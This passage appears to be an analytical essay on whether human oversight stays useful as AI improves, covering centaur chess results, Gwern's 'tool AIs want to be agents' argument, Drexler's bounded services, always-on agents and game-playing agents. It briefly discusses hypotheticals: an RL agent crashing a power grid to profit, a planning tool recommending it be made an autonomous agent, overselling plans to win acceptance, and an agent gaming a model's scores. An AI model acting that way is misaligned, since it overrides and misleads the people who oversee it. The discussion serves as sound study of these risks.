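The people who built these systems worked on them before or between matches. In chess, people have also worked with the program during the game, which is closer to Drexler's idea of human commanders choosing among options that machines propose. If a human partner improves play against strong opponents, rivals have a reason to keep people in charge of their tools, but if the partner only slows the program down or makes its moves worse, competition favours leaving the person out.

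### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion. The next year he tried playing with a computer as his partner, in a format he called Advanced Chess. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a PC running an engine, a program that chooses chess moves. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He thought the engines had stopped both players from blundering and so cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Neither team played against an engine alone, so the match could not show whether a team was stronger than its engine.

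Freestyle chess tournaments tested this. Players could use any engines, databases or human helpers they liked, and some entrants were engines playing alone. People call a team of humans and engines a centaur.

In the first big event, held online in June 2005, centaurs did far better than engines. Two entries from the chess supercomputer Hydra, running on 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1,685 and 1,398, who used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5 to 1.5, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports. Some of the grandmasters were rated about 1,000 points above the amateurs. Without computers,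 a player that far behind would expect to score about 3 points in 1,000 games.

Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with machines could beat a strong player who worked with them less well. The final had only one decisive game, which is little to base a rule on, but later research points the same way. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared tournaments for humans, centaurs and engines, and found that ordinary chess skill did not predict success in mixed teams. The people may still have contributed, because working well with engines is also a skill, and people differ in it.

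### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on experience or agreement among the engines. Each then explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misevaluate.

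They also studied their opponent. In the third game of the final, which they won, they dropped the opening they had used in the first because Dobrov had clearly prepared for it. Stephen had tested the replacement in hundreds of online games. At move 7 he played a more common move than his usual one, expecting Dobrov to answer it out of habit. Dobrov did, and then began to spend two or three minutes on each move, so they knew he was out of his preparation. Later, when nearly every engine recommended a pawn move, they moved their queen instead to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square.

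This is the kind of opponent modelling that Pluribus managed without, and lessons from one game were used in the next. It also works well against engines, which can be very predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, a leading freestyle player, prepared for an engine that played automatically, after another player had beaten it in the same opening.

A person can also direct an engine's computing time. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a game in which Erdogan Günes had to choose between two moves that his engines rated about equal. One led to a drawn endgame, while the other won through a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning move on its own, but only about half a minute to find the likely win when someone entered the next few obvious moves by hand. Houdini, without such help,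 took 80 minutes to rate the winning move even slightly higher than the other.

Günes trusted his engines, chose the other move and drew. While Günes was thinking, his opponent had noticed the winning move on his own computer. Günes therefore missed a chance to improve on his engines' choice.

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that comparing engines would be the human contribution that stayed useful longest. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he argued that a person could notice where programs disagreed and have them search deeper. But he added that it gets harder to decide which program to trust as they all approach perfect play. For example, someone who knows that one engine misjudges blocked positions can correct for it, but only until the engine stops making that mistake.

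### The lead shrinks

Engines soon did better on their own. A team that relied on Hydra won the second freestyle tournament (ChessBase, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006). The following year, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 entrants in the sixth tournament's qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the programmer Vasik Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, an international master.

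Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, looked at the quality of the moves instead of the results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines in the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for low average error. Perhaps the teams found the best move more often but made worse mistakes when they missed it. The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the engines that did well on average error had more time to calculate.

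The 2014 tournament that Nickel describes is the best direct test. It had 30 players and gave each side 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, players could choose to play as a centaur or to let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53.5 to 42.5. Nickel's figures break down by colour as follows:

| Centaurs playing engines | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
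|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Total | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

Centaurs had White more often, which is an advantage. Adjusting for this gives them a score of about 54 per cent, plus or minus about six points. That score is equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points, which could be luck.

Nickel notes that the centaurs' advantage came mostly from the opening and almost disappeared when the opening didn't give them a better position. Better hardware could also make up for the lack of a human. One private engine, running on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, scored 15–15 against centaurs. Against the other engines, centaurs scored 58 per cent.

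A centaur team won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But the final standings also reflect who had time to play. Molina points out in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that some players missed games or left an engine to play in their place.

By 2017, centaurs (humans playing with engines) had lost their lead over engines playing alone. An engine called Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, which Molina wrote under his playing name, Ozymandias, adjusts the results for problems such as disconnections and mouse slips. After 20 games, the adjusted scores were 11.5 points for Zor and another engine and 11 for three centaurs. Zor's performance rating was 11 points higher than the best centaur's, which corresponds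 to an expected score of 51.6 per cent, too close to equality for 20 games to show a difference.

Molina still thought a centaur played slightly better than an engine. In the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias called the choice between them "more a question of style than one of strength". Another participant, Jef Kaan, said he had done better as a centaur by choosing aggressive engine moves when he felt intuitively that an attack might work. Molina attributed what he believed were Kaan's two wins largely to bad moves in the opponents' opening books, the stored moves that an engine plays without calculating.

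In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern wrote that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade" and that in Go it lasted a year at most. The scores from 2005 to 2017 roughly support him on chess. One reader objected that games with complete information and limited options don't generalise to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while the results favoured people. His complaint about them is fair, but it doesn't address the reader's objection.

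### When nearly every game is a draw

About 89 per cent of the games in the 2017 event were draws, which limits what any player could have gained from a better partner. If a fraction $d$ of games are drawn and one side wins all the others, its score is

$$1-\frac{d}{2}$$

A side that never lost would score 69 per cent if 61 per cent of games were drawn, as they were between centaurs and engines in 2014, but only 55.5 per cent if 89 per cent were drawn. A human partner might therefore still understand things that the engine doesn't, but have almost no way to turn them into wins.

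Correspondence chess players have days for each move and are allowed to use engines, so a human has time to compare programs and explore unusual ideas. In 2013, Cowen reported that some freestyle players thought humans no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. Almost all games in top correspondence events are now drawn. If 98 per cent of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 51 per cent.

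Thomas Zipproth, who built a large opening book, had predicted this in the same discussion as Molina. By about 2016, he found he could repair any difficult opening by calculating and adding more lines, except in a few kinds of position, such as very closed ones. He thought most wins in the 2017 event came from errors in the opponent's book or from weak opponents. Ozymandias added that more than 90 per cent of games in an engine tournament that August were draws, for what he believed was the first time.

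Centaurs stopped winning because engines took over much of what people had been contributing, and because there was no room left in chess for anyone to do better. The second reason wouldn't apply in a conflict where both sides still make large mistakes, so a human who could spot some of them might be valuable there for much longer than in chess.

In principle, a team of a human and an engine should never be weaker than the engine alone, because the human can always play the engine's move. In practice, operating the computers takes time, and people overrule good moves or click on the wrong square. An engine playing alone also keeps calculating without interruption while its opponent thinks. To avoid weakening the team, the human has to know when to leave the engine alone, and this gets harder to judge as the engine improves.

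### Evidence from outside chess

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also tended to gain when the human was better than the AI to begin with, and to lose when the AI was better.

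Given that pattern, the 2005 result is surprising, because engines were already better than most of the people using them. But the successful teams had unusual advantages, because they had practised with their engines for years, could compare several of them, and often had minutes to spend on a move. A doctor or officer who gets one recommendation from one program has far fewer of these advantages. The average across experiments is a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps, although it doesn't reliably show what a well-trained team could do.

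Programs can now do some of the comparing too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes work by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero trained to play in different styles. When one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on some puzzles designed to defeat chess engines. Cowen had expected people to keep the job of choosing between engines, but this program does it itself.

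### Choosing moves and choosing aims

The engines that caught up with centaurs were as limited as AlphaGo. When the human partner became unnecessary, a tool without lasting aims took over choosing the moves. The chess record is therefore evidence for automation but not for open-ended agency.

It also provides very little evidence about who should choose the goal, because the rules of chess fix the goal in advance. The closest thing to such a choice came in the last game of the 2005 final, when Dobrov offered Cramton and Stephen a draw. Their engine rated the position as slightly better for them, and an engine trying to win that game would have played on. They accepted because half a point was enough to win the match.

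A programmer could easily give an engine the match score and have it accept the draw too. But someone first has to decide that the match matters more than the game, and in chess the tournament organisers have already done so. In a war, people have to decide whether taking a town is worth the lives that would be lost, or whether to accept a ceasefire that leaves the enemy in place. Being better at choosing moves doesn't qualify a program to make those decisions, and a commander who could add nothing to its tactics could still be the right person to make them.

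Commanders can also set aims before the fighting starts and revise them at intervals. This takes much less time than approving every action, which is the kind of human control Gwern's economic argument is mainly about.

In practice, however, the two kinds of choice are hard to separate. A commander deciding whether to take the town needs a forecast of the casualties, and that forecast may come from the same system that proposes the attack. If the commander can't tell a good forecast from a bad one, as Cowen expected would happen with chess engines, the system's forecast can settle the decision. Ngo's chief executive, who can no longer improve on an AI's advice, is in much the same position. Chess players never face this problem in full, because the engine forecasts the result of the game, which is also what the player cares about.

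## Does AlphaGo show that agents will outcompete tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise people, and he uses AlphaGo as one of his examples. Human partners stopped giving chess engines a clear advantage within about a decade, and he expects much the same wherever AI is useful.

The idea of a tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result.

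### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern starts with economics. People ask for directions because they want to be somewhere else, so a system that takes them there is worth more than one that gives good advice. Waiting for a person's approval also slows a system down. If the person overseeing a trading program accounts for a fraction $h$ of the total delay, removing that person makes the process faster by a factor of

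$$\frac{1}{1-h}$$

When the program and the person each take a second, $h$ is 0.5 and removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a faster program takes a tenth of a second, the person accounts for ten-elevenths of the delay, and removing them makes the process 11 times as fast. The speedup from removing the person therefore grows as the program gets faster.

Gwern also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Gwern admits that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

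### Choosing what to compute

His less obvious claim is that agents will also be better at thinking. AI systems involve many choices, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a question, which examples to learn from and how to design the network. A system that learns to make these choices well can get better answers from the same computing power.

A program can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the setting on a dial, between 0 and 1, above which a machine overheats. If it tries settings at random, it needs roughly 1,000 trials to find the answer to within 0.001. If it instead tries the midpoint, discards half the range and repeats, it needs about 10. For an allowed error of $\epsilon$, the number of trials falls from around $1/\epsilon$ to around $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$.

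Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only give advice. It should therefore match the tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

That assumption matters a lot because extra options help only a player who knows when to use them, as the human partners of chess engines found.

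### What AlphaGo contributes

In Gwern's account, AlphaGo began as a pure tool, a network that predicted the next move in human games. Self-play then raised it from professional to superhuman level by letting it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

This gives self-play too much credit, since the 2016 program still relied on the network trained on human games to suggest moves. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is a better example for Gwern's argument.

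A footnote in the essay gives a more specific reason for a program to generate its own experience. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move. Good players don't play out ladders that are bound to fail, so a program trained only on their games may not have learned how to respond to one. A program that explores will have experience with such moves and their results. But exploration leaves gaps too. KataGo trained on millions of games against itself and still didn't learn to detect when its rings of stones were in danger.

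Self-play and search are both ways of choosing what to compute, and AlphaGo did both inside DeepMind's computers. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo displayed each move on a screen, and a member of DeepMind's team placed the stone on the board. This comes close to making AlphaGo a tool by Karnofsky's definition, although the team member always played the move shown.

The word "agent" has several meanings in this argument. It can mean a system that acts without human approval, such as a trading program that buys shares on its own. It can also mean a system that chooses its own computations, such as a search that selects which line to examine next, or a system with lasting aims, which keeps working towards some outcome after its assigned task has ended.

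AlphaGo is good evidence that choosing computations makes a program stronger. It provides little evidence about acting without approval, and none about lasting aims, because DeepMind never compared it with a version that had them. A program can also choose its own computations without having lasting aims, as the program with the dial did when it chose all ten of its trials and then had nothing left to do.

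### Reinforcement learning as a way to build tools

Drexler accepts much of the same technical evidence. He and Gwern both cite a 2016 project in which Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern uses it to argue that agency makes AI more intelligent, while Drexler uses it as an example of reinforcement learning producing something that is not an agent, in this case a network design. The training system tries out designs and improves them, and developers decide what to do with the result.

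He also doubts that training one system end to end on everything is the best way to get broad abilities. A driving program that learned only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball, although this happens all the time in playgrounds. It would do better with a separate model of human behaviour that had learned from many settings. A general agent would need the same abilities inside it. If these abilities are in separate components, developers can test each one and use some systems to find faults in the plans that others propose.

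Language models have weakened this argument, because one network can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. In his 2023 update, Drexler conceded that these models significantly undercut his claim that a single general system would be too complex, though he didn't think they refuted it. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of systems with limited tasks.

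None of this makes reinforcement learning safe in itself. Drexler imagines giving a system full access to the internet and training it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet that a share price will fall, then crash a power grid to make it fall. The same method trained AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's task and available actions were far more limited.

### How fast are strategic decisions?

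Like Gwern, Drexler expects competition to push people out of tasks that require fast decisions, such as missile guidance and high-frequency trading. But he thinks people lose little by keeping control of strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

People can approve a fast response in advance. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades even though it allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could also choose quickly from a short list of good options. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

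Gwern's point about delay applies here too. Suppose planning a campaign takes 30 days, including one day for the commander's decisions. Removing the commander makes planning only about 3 per cent faster. But if AI cuts the other 29 days to one, the commander's decisions take half the time, and removing the commander doubles the speed.

A side may still gain little from this extra speed. If moving the troops takes three weeks, finishing the plan a day earlier isn't much of an advantage. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where physical work takes most of the time, and weaker for something like an attack on computer networks, where a new plan can take effect almost immediately.

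### A planner that recommends itself

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that even if people keep the final decision, a tool might advise them to give it up. When someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The tool might also become an agent as a side effect of a complicated plan, or people might end up consulting it constantly and always following its advice.

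A reader objected that a tool told to do something and stop won't create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what is in the plan. The tool could propose an agent that runs for years, and then stop.

AlphaGo can't make such a proposal because its plans contain only Go moves. A military planning system might, since it would need a model of what computers can do, including the one it runs on. Someone would still have to accept the proposal, so it matters whether training rewards the system for being persuasive.

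Drexler suggests a way to avoid rewarding persuasion. Here is an example with invented figures, in which a rejected plan is worth nothing:

| Plan | Chance that the client accepts | Value if accepted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Oversold | 90% | 60 | 54 |

If developers reward the system for actual results, it learns to offer the oversold plan. They can instead reward it for how well a plan would work if accepted. The chance of acceptance then doesn't affect its score, so it gains nothing by misleading the client and learns to offer the honest plan. Drexler warns that competition could still favour persuasive systems, because customers may buy the advice they find most appealing.

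His suggestion doesn't fully answer Armstrong. Turning the tool into an agent could still be the plan that would have the highest value if the client accepted it. The client would then get an honest recommendation to do it, and would have to see the danger and refuse.

### How much of the intelligence comes from acting?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where a system's intelligence comes from. He thinks most of the work of making a model intelligent goes into predicting existing text, which doesn't require the model to act. He compares language models to forklifts in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He still expects people to build useful agents, and he doesn't think humans must always approve what those agents do.

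Barak estimates that 99.9 per cent of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into training it to predict text. The rest went into a light "adapter" that turns the predictor into a chatbot. Training on trillions of pieces of text would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. A share-trading agent built on GPT-4 would therefore be mostly a predictor, with a thin layer on top that makes it an agent.

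This is almost the reverse of Gwern's account of AlphaGo, in which prediction was only the first step. The difference may come from Go itself, because a computer can easily play millions of games and always determine who won. Most real tasks are much harder to repeat and score. Barak's figure is from 2023, and developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, especially to improve reasoning, so the share is probably lower now.

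We can't tell how a finished system will behave from which parts of its training used the most computation. A small amount of extra training can turn a predictor into a system that acts for hours. Training on prediction alone can also produce agent-like behaviour. Gwern says that dangerous planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents.

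### How people use agents now

People have adopted agents quickly, as Gwern predicted. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a code-hosting site, has more than doubled since late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of those who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human workers for the same job, 83 per cent preferred the agent.

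Most of these agents had little freedom. In the same survey, 68 per cent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Two-thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, so removing the person to save a few seconds would rarely have mattered. Pan and colleagues found that companies deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. Their figures are rough because they come from 86 systems in 2025 and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) describes a similar pattern at 12 companies. When these companies gave agents whole tasks, they typically chose bounded jobs such as reviewing code, and people or automated tests checked the results.

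People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but its longest stretches (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped approving every action and instead stepped in when something went wrong.

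*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 products and found six with business agents that can start a task when an email arrives or a database changes, then finish it without human involvement.

Gwern was therefore largely right that people would let AI act without approving every step, and Drexler was right that they would mostly want it for assigned tasks that end. But the tasks may be short because agents are still unreliable, the main problem developers reported to Pan and colleagues. If so, people will probably assign longer ones as the systems improve. Most of these agents do office work or programming, where nobody is trying to defeat them, so their success is weak evidence about how agents would perform in conflict.

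The hardest cases to classify are the "always-on" agents that became popular in late 2026. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, in September, and says that a dot "can work towards your goals 24/7" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Meta's agent, Muse, had handled company data at 39 per cent of firms within six weeks of its launch, according to monitoring data cited in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026).

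Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that always-on agents spend most of their time asleep. An event or a timer wakes the agent, which completes a task, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Each run is bounded, much like a game of Go. Unlike AlphaGo, the agent can prepare for its next run by saving a note or setting a timer, and the series of runs has no planned end.

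According to Reynar, one early tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. Nobody had assigned the task, but the dot was working for the tester, who made the final decision. An agent like this can have a persistent goal, since it acts now for the sake of later runs, but the goal comes from a person who can change it or switch the agent off. Each run fits Drexler's definition of a service, but the whole series doesn't because it has no time limit. Ngo expected the same of any system that manages long and complicated plans.

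## Can one agent play games it has never seen?

An always-on agent gets its goal from a person, who can change it at any time. AlphaGo's developers, by contrast, fixed its goal in training and would have had to train a new network to change it. Since 2021, DeepMind and others have built agents that receive the goal as part of their input, so a single network can play many games, including some it never trained on. These agents are a good test of whether a wider range of skills brings longer-lasting goals.

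### The goal as an input

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D space that generates its own worlds and games. For each task, software lays out some terrain, adds coloured objects and gives each player a goal made of simple conditions. A player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else keep an opponent in view. If $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 when condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each step is

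$$r=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}$$

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if the player satisfies at least one option.

A match lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. In hide and seek, the seeker earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it can see the hider, and the hider earns 1 for each remaining step. If the seeker can see the hider for 600 steps, it earns 600 and the hider earns 300 (ignoring discounting).

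Each player receives its own goal but not the other players' goals. It doesn't receive its reward during play, so it has to work out from the goal whether it is succeeding.

Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not work well enough, so the team's system kept changing the tasks as the agents improved. Each new generation of agents began by learning from the previous one. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, though it only had to meet the goal for a single step to do so. It also played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that were not in its training. When the agent didn't know what to do, it often tried things until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

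Rohin Shah's test is whether a system's goal predicts its behaviour in new situations. By that standard, the XLand agent has a clearer goal than AlphaGo Zero, because the same network plays differently when someone changes its goal from seeking to hiding. However, the agent pursues the goal for only two minutes.

Stooke and colleagues call the training "open-ended" because the system never runs out of new tasks. The term describes the training and doesn't mean that the agent has open-ended aims.

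### Learning from one attempt to the next

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, gets several attempts at the same task and keeps its memory between them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with people on 30 new tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people. Its weights stayed the same, so everything it learned about a task was in its memory.

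AdA's training counts the rewards from all the attempts together, which can make it worthwhile to do badly at first. Suppose a safe approach earns 5 points on every attempt. Experimenting earns only 2 on the first attempt but reveals a method that earns 9 on each later one. Over $k$ attempts, the totals are

$$5k \quad\text{and}\quad 2+9(k-1)$$

With one attempt, the safe approach wins by 5 to 2. With two, experimenting wins by 11 to 10.

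AdA has a reason to lose one attempt in order to learn from it, because its episode covers the whole series of attempts. The objection from conflict assumed that a bounded system would have no such reason. AdA is still bounded, since its memory resets when the series ends and it has no later attempts to prepare for.

This only partly answers the objection. AdA's developers decide which attempts belong together, but in a war nobody knows which engagement will be the last. Each attempt also restarts the same task, whereas an enemy may come back with a different plan.

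### Following instructions in commercial games

XLand's games all use the same few kinds of object and condition. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced DeepMind's SIMA, which plays a variety of 3D games, most of them commercial. It follows everyday instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It gets only the screen image from the game and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a person does, so it needs no special connection to each game. Some basic skills carried over to games it hadn't trained on, but many tasks were still too hard.

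Its successor, SIMA 2, is a version of Google's language model Gemini that learned mainly from recordings of people playing. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the agent can reason before it acts. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house and went there.

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 kinds of task and the first SIMA managed two. SIMA 2 tried each kind of task from 15 starting points and presumably did not need to succeed from all of them, so its success rate was not necessarily 52 per cent. In both games, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's.

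People new to the games succeeded about 19 per cent of the time on a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent on a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a first-time player.

The team compared SIMA 2 only with people's first attempts, because a person learns how a game works within two or three tasks and is then no longer a beginner. The comparison therefore leaves out one of people's main advantages, since SIMA 2 has a short memory and can't learn a game that way during play. SIMA 2 was also relatively weak at combat, which often requires quick and precise control.

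The team trained SIMA 2 to stop when it finishes a task. Some training examples show the agent doing nothing after it finishes, and some tests limit how many actions it can take after that point. This training makes it easier to give the agent one instruction after another, and it is a simple example of teaching a general agent to treat its task as bounded.

### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game without recordings of humans playing it. One Gemini model generates tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

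The SIMA Team first tried this on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. An agent that trains on a model's scores may learn to get high scores without getting better at the game, so the team had good reason to check its actual progress too. In a second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, the trained agent got much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

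Here a model chooses the tasks, and the team writes that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". This is closer to open-ended agency than anything AlphaGo did. But SIMA 2 itself still receives one instruction at a time, and the model that chooses the tasks follows a prompt to focus on skills that help with progress in the game. The researchers set that purpose and decide how long the process runs.

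Drexler could describe each part as a service. Ngo's concern about overseers would apply if the model choosing the tasks also had to decide what the practice was for.

### Games without instructions

Someone still has to tell SIMA 2 what to do. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, players have to discover both the rules and the aim. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

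The designers avoided anything resembling existing games and checked that the new games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the median among people who completed it. A player who needs no more actions than the median on every level scores 100 per cent. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public ones.

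The best language models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
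| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model retains during a game. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. For OpenAI's models, the adapted setup also keeps their private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. Without these features, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move. Turning them on raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

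The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, which scored 17.5 per cent on the standard setup and 98 per cent on the adapted one. Memory is very important in these games, but it only has to last until the game ends.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules and positions in a shorthand it made up for the game. MuZero needed a long training run to learn how a game works, but GPT-6 Astra learns this within a single game, without any change to its weights.

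The designer of each game has already chosen how to win it, and the player has to find out how. A player who chose a different goal, such as making an attractive pattern with the coloured cells, would probably score nothing. ARC Prize's listing of "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and the 2026 paper's reference to the agent's "own intrinsic drive", therefore overstate what the games require.

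ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Some include guards and patrols, but none has an opponent that changes its strategy in response to the player. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can beat an opponent that adapts.

### Generalists and specialists

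Language models play against each other in Game Arena, a platform run by Google's data science site Kaggle. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced it in August 2025 as a way to rank models over many games. In the first chess event, the models received only text and could not use tools such as chess engines. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament, according to the chess site Chessdom.

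Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes how Google later added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf rankings in January 2026. They could detect when a player's votes contradicted the player's statements and use this to persuade their teammates.

These rankings compare language models only with each other, so they don't measure how the models would do against Stockfish or Pluribus. The StarCraft bots that GPT-6 Astra wrote in an hour rarely beat the best bots written by people, which gives a rough idea of the gap in that one game.

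General training makes it easier for an agent to specialise. When Stooke and colleagues gave the XLand agent about 30 minutes of extra training on a new task, it improved greatly, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. But broad knowledge alone is not enough. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro completed only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the games SIMA 2 had trained on. Gameplay training also lowered SIMA 2's maths score to about 15 per cent below the original model's.

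A general agent that can write code can also build a specialist while it plays. Schema, the system from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has a language model write a game's rules as a program. It tests the program against what has happened so far, then uses it to plan. Schema reached 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing their weights. It retried low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat.

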